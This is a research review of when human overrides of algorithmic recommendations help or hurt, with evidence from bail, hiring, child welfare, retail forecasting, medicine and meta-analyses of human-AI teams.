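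Angelova and colleagues' finding does not necessarily conflict with the randomized trial of the PSA, in which the algorithm made more errors than judges working without it. The two studies tested different algorithms, and the city that Angelova and colleagues studied had developed its own and tested it on local defendants. The studies also measured different things. The trial's researchers counted needless harshness as an error, whereas Angelova and colleagues fixed the release rate, so an algorithm was not penalized for being too strict. An algorithm can rank defendants better than judges do even if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

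### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in experience, demographics and political affiliation. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one clear difference in their backgrounds was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

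Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, they built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts the algorithm used, much as Goldberg did with clinicians. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so what they added to those facts was useful. The weaker judges added mostly noise and did worse than the model of theirs.

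The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial staff had noted in the file. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores. This did not detectably improve the misconduct rate.

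In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. A court might use these answers in training, but judges' accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of how they decide.

The better judges were also more likely to impose conditions such as drug treatment or counseling, while the weaker judges were more likely to set money bail. This complicates the result, as supervision does in the probation studies. If treatment prevents misconduct, some of the better judges may have done well because they chose good conditions, not because they predicted well. Their decisions would be just as valuable, but a court could then benefit from combining the algorithm's predictions with the judges' choice of conditions, without letting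 the judges override the predictions.

Letting only the top 10 percent of judges override the algorithm would be hard, because Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify which judges were good. For most individual judges, the estimates were too imprecise to separate skill from luck, even with several years of cases.

### Recommendations and blame

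People may accept or reject a recommendation for reasons largely unrelated to how accurate they think it is. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

Albright argues that the results are consistent with recommendations changing how much blame a judge risks for a decision. If a defendant commits a crime after his release, a judge who followed a recommendation to release him can cite it in her defense, but a judge who released him against a recommendation cannot. A judge could therefore respond to a recommendation without learning anything new about the defendant.

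A low override rate may not reliably measure agreement, because staff may follow the tool either because they think it is right or only because it protects them from blame. Fear of blame could also help explain why probation officers raise levels much more often than they lower them. If so, asking officers to be more careful may not change much while they face no consequences for a needless increase.

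### Aims other than prediction

Rearrest is a fair test of an override only if the decision was supposed to depend on the risk of rearrest. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly because its legal aim is narrow. They point out that judges may pursue several aims when sentencing, and that algorithms often address only some of them.

A risk score can conflict with proportionality, the principle that a punishment should fit the crime. A shoplifter may be almost certain to steal again, but that doesn't justify sending him to prison for ten years. If a judge gives him a shorter sentence and he does steal again, she has not made a mistake, because she never predicted that he wouldn't. A risk score can also conflict with mercy, as when a judge spares a prisoner who is dying or has small children to look after.

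These aims explain little of the probation record. Mercy would lead officers to lower supervision levels, but they almost always raised them. Proportionality limits how severely a court may treat someone, so it doesn't justify supervising a man more closely for a risk he doesn't pose. A better defense of the sex offense policy is that the crimes are so harmful that even a small chance of one justifies precautions. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers argued for erring on the side of caution. But moving someone from low to high meant about 24 more contacts a year, which burdened him and took up time the officer could have spent on people with higher scores. The policy would be justified only if the contacts prevented serious crimes, and the federal studies don't show whether they did.

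An official with a good reason of this kind can depart from the recommendation without changing the prediction. The judge can record that the shoplifter's risk is high and that a long sentence would still be unjust. The probation officer can leave a man's risk level at low and note that his location monitoring will take extra hours. Later outcomes can then show whether the risk level was right, and a court or supervisor can judge the other reason on its merits.

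## What overrides have done in hiring, child welfare, retail and medicine

Most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and hiring managers who often went against a job test also got worse results. But workers on a child welfare hotline rejected many of the wrong risk scores that a software fault had produced, and buyers at a car parts retailer raised profits when they overrode an algorithm's advice about new products. In medicine, researchers first concluded that doctors' departures from a guideline were mostly mistakes, but they now think those departures may have been justified.

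### Hiring against a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The firms gave applicants an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, from best to worst. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

The main outcome was how long new workers stayed. Turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. After a firm introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25 percent longer, which suggests that the ratings contained useful information.

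Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one in the same pool. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. For example, a manager with two jobs to fill might have three green (higher-rated) applicants and two yellow ones. If she hires one of each, she passes over two greens for a yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is one-third.

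The average exception rate was 22 percent. Among managers at the same location, those whose rate was one standard deviation above the average, or about 10 percentage points, hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The result held after adjusting for differences in the applicants' ratings. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test, and a location one standard deviation above the average lost more than half of the benefit.

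The researchers could see whom each manager hired but not who had received an offer. If the green applicants had all turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely.

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4 percent longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when managers had hired reds first. Greens passed over for reds stayed 14 percent longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed 12 percent longer. But this check leaves out applicants the managers never hired, who may have been weaker.

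The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, based on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. Faster work could have been a good reason to accept someone who would leave sooner.

Some exceptions may have been right, but managers who made a lot of them were probably acting on bias or bad judgment as well as on real information. They also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since they generally did not supervise the people they hired. A manager choosing someone for her own team, for more complex work, may do better.

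### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

When someone calls Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing these workers a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from government records about the family. The score estimated the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the screen labeled the investigation mandatory, though a worker could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

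The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the real figures, so the screen had shown the wrong scores for some families. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used recalculated scores to see what workers had done when shown a wrong score.

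Workers often overrode scores that were wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the screen labeled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labeled by mistake. They were less good at resisting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as other cases with the same displayed score.

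The workers gave the scores some weight. After the county introduced them, workers investigated more of the high-scoring families and fewer of the low-scoring ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent.

But the results don't show that workers noticed the fault. A worker who read a family's records and gave her own reading some weight would depart more often from a wrong score than from a right one, even if she never suspected an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still look up the original records and had done the job before the score existed. Workers who have always had a score might check the records less carefully, but the study could not test this.

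The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right. Later events provide some evidence that workers were. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. However, this outcome exists only for investigated families, so the study has the same selective labels problem as research on bail.

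### Racial disparities in investigations

Cheng and colleagues compared the same county's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then told the team that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, so they repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated under the tool alone, in cases where workers had a choice.

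| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues compare the second and third rows and conclude that workers reduced the disparity the tool would have produced. That comparison is not quite fair, because investigating every high-risk child would have covered about 59 percent of the Black and white children, while the workers investigated about 47 percent. But the last row suggests that a stricter cut-off would not have removed the difference, since the gap would still have been wider than the workers' if the county had investigated only the children with the mandatory label. The workers prevented the tool from widening the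 disparity, but the first row shows that their own gap had hardly changed since before the tool was introduced.

The researchers could not observe which children were in danger, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean the decisions were more accurate. In their original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate, and the study does not show whether the overrides protected children better than the tool alone would have.

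Giving workers access to an algorithm's risk score can also reduce racial disparities. It did so in investigations of children with low scores in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection. The researchers suggest that workers without a score may have relied partly on stereotypes, and that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead.

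These decisions also depend on an agency's resources. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the overall rate of investigation stayed the same because the county was already investigating as many families as it could. A worker who declines a "mandatory" case may agree that the risk is high but consider other cases more urgent.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, found a similar influence in homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers used past placements to infer the rule that caseworkers usually seemed to follow, then looked at departures from it. Caseworkers departed from the rule in favor of a type of housing more often when places of that type had recently opened up. Departures were also more common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The caseworkers had not seen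 the rule, so these were not overrides of advice. Still, a manager who sees a rise in overrides should check whether capacity has changed before concluding that the model has got worse.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Manufacturers and retailers often use software to forecast demand for each product, then let planners adjust the forecast. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with later sales. At three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

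Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe the same four companies in more detail. Planners at a food company changed 91 percent of the forecasts. At a national retailer, four people had more than 26,000 forecasts to make every week and changed about 8 percent. Many changes were tiny, as if the planners wanted to show they were doing their job.

At the companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. But more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. For example, if the software forecasts sales of 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 units to 70. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage. They calculate that if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error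 would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

That figure probably exaggerates the harm, because percentage errors can be much larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low. A forecast of 600 units when sales are 200 is off by 200 percent, while a forecast of 200 when sales are 600 is off by only 67 percent, though both miss by 400 units. But upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which the choice of measure can't explain, so optimism is still a likely cause.

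Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did better because planners are wary of making a big change that senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so they make one only when they have reliable information, such as news of a promotion that the software doesn't take into account. But none of the four companies kept good records of why planners had changed a forecast, so the researchers could not check whether the large adjustments had better reasons behind them.

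When the retailer's planners adjusted forecasts, they were often estimating how much stock the stores would need to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. Measured against sales, their upward changes doubled the average error from 32 to 65 percent. That comparison was unfair, but the study could not show that their stock levels were right. The planners still called their figures forecasts, so other managers could easily have misread them.

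A later analysis is less encouraging about adjustments in general. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products.

### An experiment with store buyers

The best evidence on overrides in business comes from Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*. An American car parts retailer used an algorithm to identify products that sold too poorly to keep on the shelf. Its buyers could keep products the algorithm had marked for removal, and they did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

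For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Researchers could see what happened to the same product with and without the override, which is impossible in most studies of bail, hiring or child welfare. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77 percent less profitable.

For products new to the market, however, the buyers' overrides raised profits by more than 23 percent. Overrides still lowered profits overall because most car parts are established products or in decline, and the buyers did worse than the algorithm on both.

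A new product has no sales history for an algorithm to use, but buyers can ask people who know how it is selling elsewhere. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. Well before customers start asking other stores for a part, the manufacturer may therefore know that it often fails. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers often exchanged such information.

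The experiment shows that overriding the algorithm on new products was profitable, but not that conversations with suppliers were the reason. Buyers may instead have done well simply because the algorithm was poor at judging products with little history. A retailer could test the two explanations by recording which overrides relied on information from a supplier and comparing them with the rest. The experiment also covered only products that buyers wanted to keep and the algorithm would have removed, so it cannot show whether buyers would have been good at finding products that the algorithm had wrongly kept.

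### Doctors who depart from a guideline

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes a stroke about five times more likely. Blood thinners such as warfarin reduce the risk but can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors can use a score called CHADS2 to help decide whom to treat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. Guidelines recommend basing treatment on the score but give no explicit advice on how to account for the risk of bleeding.

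In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) examined how nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system treated about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients. They assumed that a doctor knew about the score once it appeared in the doctor's notes. Even after that, doctors departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases.

The researchers could not observe how a patient would have fared with the opposite treatment, so they used data from eight randomized trials to estimate how much warfarin would help different kinds of patients. Warfarin reduced the risk of a stroke by about 3 percentage points for some patients and about 6 for others. The researchers concluded that departures from the guideline generally made outcomes worse. If doctors had written the same number of prescriptions but given them to the patients with the highest scores, they would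 have prevented 14 percent more strokes for each bleed they caused.

The trials contained too little information to show which patients warfarin would cause to bleed. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the research, addresses this gap. Patients who would benefit most from warfarin also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding without it, so the effect of following the guideline depends on whether warfarin is more dangerous for these patients.

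Take two groups of 100 patients. In group A, eight patients would have a bleed without treatment, and in group B, two would.

| | Strokes prevented | Extra bleeds if the harm is unrelated to prior risk | Extra bleeds if the harm is proportional to prior risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Group B | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |

Suppose a bleed is as bad as a stroke. If the extra bleeding is unrelated to prior risk, treating group A prevents three more events than it causes and treating group B has no net benefit, so a guideline that puts group A first is correct. If the extra bleeding is proportional to prior risk, treatment prevents 1.2 more events than it causes in group A and 1.8 more in group B, so group B should come first.

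Abaluck and colleagues simulated how doctors with these prescribing habits would do under each assumption. If the harm was unrelated to prior risk, no doctor did better than the guideline. If the harm was proportional to prior risk, more than 90 percent of doctors did better, and strictly following the guideline could be worse than choosing patients at random.

The trials don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Among patients who received warfarin, those with a higher predicted risk bled more often, which fits the second assumption. But among untreated patients, the prediction didn't identify who would bleed, so it may not be a reliable measure of risk.

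If the doctors were right, they were accounting for bleeding risk, a harm that the guideline leaves out. But that risk is relevant to every patient who might take the drug, so it belongs in the guideline once researchers have measured how it changes the effect of treatment.

Doctors also shouldn't be judged by how often they override recommendations. Suppose prescribing software gives 100 warnings about drug interactions, and only five concern a real danger to the patient. A doctor who overrides only the other 95 has made no mistakes. A doctor who overrides 90, including all five dangerous ones, has a lower override rate but a much worse record. A hospital can tell the two apart only if someone reviews the patients' records. If most of the overrides are right, the hospital should improve the warnings.

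### When overrides helped

The hotline workers did well when the model had a faulty input and they could see the correct figure. This is a plausible reason to keep people involved, but the evidence comes from one fault in one county. The workers also needed their own access to the records. If they had seen only the score, or a summary with the same false zeros, they would have had little information beyond the call itself.

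The car parts buyers did well when they could have had recent information from outside the company. The profit result for new products comes from a randomized experiment, so it is strong evidence about that retailer, but no other study here tests the same thing. The evidence that buyers learned from their suppliers is weaker because it comes from interviews.

Broader evidence supports the idea that people do better when they have a large and specific reason to override. Large adjustments to sales forecasts helped at three companies, all in the same study. The few probation officers who lowered people's risk levels also seem to have chosen well. But in both cases, researchers inferred from the results that the reasons were good, without examining the reasons themselves.

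The hiring managers could get extra information from interviews and resumes, but those who made more exceptions still hired people who left sooner. Unlike the buyers, who could see whether a product sold, the managers rarely worked with the people they had chosen. This may be why they did worse than the buyers, but the jobs differed in too many other ways to be sure.

A company can choose the wrong policy if it looks only at the average effect of overrides. The car parts retailer could have banned all overrides because they lost money overall, even though those for new products were profitable. Because adjustments improved forecasts overall, the forecasters' companies could have allowed all of them, including the small and optimistic ones that made forecasts worse.

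## Whether people and AI together beat AI alone

Studies of courts, firms and hospitals usually have to estimate what would have happened without people's overrides. Experiments can measure it by having people alone, AI alone and people with AI judge the same cases. Across several hundred experiments, people did better on average with AI than without it. Far fewer experiments also tested AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone.

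### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that a person performs better with AI than without it. Synergy is harder, because the person and the AI together must beat whichever is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent of the time with an AI's advice. This was augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time.

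If the researchers had not tested the AI alone, they would have known only that people improved by 14 points with its help. With that same improvement, people could have done better than an AI that was right 60 percent of the time or much worse than one that was right 95 percent of the time.

Augmentation is still the right comparison when law or ethics rules out letting the AI decide alone, since the choice is then between a person with AI and a person without it. Otherwise, an organization needs to know how well people perform alone, how well the AI performs alone, and how well they perform together. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* recommends measuring this with randomized experiments, and reports Vaccaro's warning that organizations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

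### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most used older, non-generative AI. Across 370 effect sizes, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (augmentation, g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (synergy, g = −0.23).

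In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the synergy figure largely measures the effect of letting people override AI. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), even though the advice helped people a great deal.

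The team that ran the hotel review experiment also asked people to classify pictures of birds, using the same design and an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, but they did not test this. Another explanation, which could also be true, follows from the arithmetic of overrides. Careless overrides do more damage when the AI is more accurate.

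The type of task also mattered. Synergy was −0.27 for decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creative tasks such as writing. The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Overriding an AI recommendation is a decision, so the loss on decision tasks is more relevant here.

The comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because researchers pick the better of people alone and AI alone after seeing their scores. If the two are equally good, chance will put one ahead, and the combination is then compared with a score inflated by luck. This matters most when people and AI score about the same, so it is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54.

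Vaccaro and colleagues point out that an organization may want to keep people involved if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Most of the experiments used a single measure of performance that treats all errors alike, so they cannot show whether people prevent such errors.

### Experiments with generative AI

Two years later the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. They examined 15,495 records and included 420 papers. The table compares the averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

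| | Experiments up to mid-2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is a largely independent check on the first. The second analysis does not show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the confidence intervals for synergy overlap and the experiments involved different tasks.

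The synergy figure is much less certain than the augmentation figure. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, though the loss remained statistically significant. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished.

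Results also varied widely. More than 90 percent of the variation between effect sizes reflected real differences between experiments or outcomes, rather than chance differences in who took part. The average also mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality, so working with a chatbot might lower the performance of a particular hospital's doctors by more than 0.35 standard deviations, or might improve it.

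Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that could explain the variation. People gained more from AI that was better than they were. Arrangements that split the work between the person and the AI did better on both augmentation and synergy. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. These findings are exploratory because the team tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one feature often share others.

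The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves as a "sanity check". A second AI agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 percent about full papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes from the 30 papers whose figures it checked. This is reassuring about the figures, but models from different companies can misread an experiment in the same way, and no independent researchers have audited the results.

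The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so much of the AI in it is probably well behind the best available. Better AI would not necessarily produce synergy, because in the earlier experiments the combination lost most where the AI was stronger than the person.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined what people do wrong with good advice, which an average over many experiments cannot show. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from Stanford's hospitals.

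The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The predictions came from an image model trained on about 220,000 X-rays. The model gave a probability for each possible abnormality but had no access to the history. For each abnormality, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, then decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

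Some radiologists judged the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the AI's earlier prediction. This let the researchers compare each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test that doctors could give to every patient. The researchers therefore counted an abnormality as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50 percent. "Accurate" here means close to the specialists' view, which could be wrong. The results held up when the researchers set the standard in several other ways.

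The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with a radiologist's own estimates would have raised the AUC to 0.88, so the two together could have beaten the AI alone, but only slightly.

The radiologists used the AI, moving their estimates about 18 percent closer to its predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4 percent longer. Clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

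The average effect was small because gains in some cases roughly cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. These losses suggest that radiologists combined the evidence incorrectly, since more evidence would not make someone who used it correctly less accurate on average.

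Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as if it were independent of their own reading of the X-ray. In the model that best fit their behavior, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. The correct weight for each would be 1.

Some AI predictions made radiologists less accurate, and underweighting cannot explain why. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still becomes more accurate, because she moves her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. She becomes less accurate only if she moves it too far or in the wrong direction, and treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own assessment can cause either.

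### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia. A radiologist looks at a patient's X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 40 percent, while the AI puts it at 30 percent. These estimates are easier to combine as odds, meaning the chance that the patient has pneumonia divided by the chance that he does not.

- Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds are 10/90, or 1/9.
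- The radiologist's 40 percent is odds of 2/3, which is 6 times the starting odds.
- The AI's 30 percent is odds of 3/7, which is about 3.86 times the starting odds.

If the radiologist and the AI had used unrelated evidence, multiplying would be correct. For example, the radiologist might have known only about the patient's cough and fever, while the AI had only the X-ray. The combined odds would then be 1/9 × 6 × 3.86, or about 2.57, which is a 72 percent probability of pneumonia.

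Now suppose that both estimates were based on the same shadow on the X-ray, and that the AI's estimate already reflected everything the radiologist noticed. The AI's 30 percent is then the best estimate, and she should lower her 40 percent to match it. If she multiplies anyway, she counts the shadow twice and arrives at 72 percent, although both estimates were below 50 percent.

Giving the AI less weight reduces this error but does not remove it. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, which apply to the logarithms of the odds, the result is

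0.26 × ln(3.86) + 0.88 × ln(2/3) ≈ −0.01

This corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent. The radiologist should have lowered her estimate by ten points but raises it by ten.

The example also shows why uncertain predictions did the most harm. When an abnormality is rare, a prediction of 30 percent is well above the starting rate, so the radiologist raises her estimate even if it was already above 30 percent. A prediction of 2 percent is below the starting rate, so she lowers her estimate, which is usually right. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20 and 60 percent raised the radiologists' average estimates, when correct use of the evidence would have lowered them.

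In about 22 percent of the radiologists' assessments, the AI's prediction would shift the assessment in one direction if they treated it as independent of what they already knew, and in the opposite direction if they accounted for the overlap. Seeing the prediction made them less accurate in these cases, as the theory implies.

The same mistake can occur in any job where a person and a model use the same file. Probation officers made it when they overrode risk scores because of facts the scores already included. Agreement between a person and a model is stronger evidence when the person used information the model did not have.

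Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested two possible remedies in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). People could be trained to combine probabilities, or AI could be trained to concentrate on information that the person is not already using. Training an AI this way might make it less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist. The right remedy may differ between jobs. In another experiment by Moehring's team, fact-checkers also underused an AI, but mainly because they overrated their own information.

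About half of the radiologists did improve with the AI, and the experiment tested only one way of presenting its predictions. It also used past cases, so the radiologists' answers did not affect anyone's treatment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines live clinical use of an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot but the AI had found none, both agreed that there was no clot on 54 percent of follow-up scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved real clots before the second scan, so the figure is not an error rate for overrides.

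### Doctors with language models

Besides getting a probability from a language model, a doctor can ask it questions, read its reasons and argue with it. This might make it easier to notice errors by either the doctor or the model, but the best-known early test gave little support to this idea.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of the doctors could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, along with their usual resources. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

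The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent. The results therefore did not show even augmentation, where people do better with AI than without it, although every doctor whose transcripts survived had used the model.

The gap between 92 and 76 percent probably overstates how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, whereas the doctors had to write their own. The scoring also rewarded thoroughness, and a model can list evidence for and against three diagnoses more easily than a doctor with an hour for six cases. Other doctors had already selected and summarized the facts, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4 could gather them from a patient. The trial also did not test why the doctors failed to benefit, as *Augmentation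 or erosion?* points out.

Later trials were more favorable to the doctors. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that the physicians using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

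In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the 2023 cases with a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work as a colleague. The doctor and the model each analyzed the case. The model then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticized both sets of diagnoses. Some of the 70 doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the others saw it afterward.

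| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis afterward | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups of doctors with AI did significantly better than doctors with only their usual resources, which is evidence of augmentation. The AI alone still had the highest score, so the trial provides no evidence of synergy. Its lead over either group was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that they were equally good.

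Some of the gain may not be due to the AI. The 75 percent seems to be the initial score of the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. They then had a second chance at each case, and some might have improved their answers just by looking again.

Everett and colleagues also found that the model's analysis was not always independent of the doctor's. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the model's supposedly separate list 48 percent of the time. When the model went first, this happened 3 percent of the time. The model had probably picked up diagnoses from the doctor's answer, so the match may not have been independent confirmation that the doctor was right.

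Wider evidence from medicine also shows more augmentation than synergy. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely perform as well as they could. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 71 to 83 percent with a language model. But when they were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer only 64 percent of the time.

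A generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

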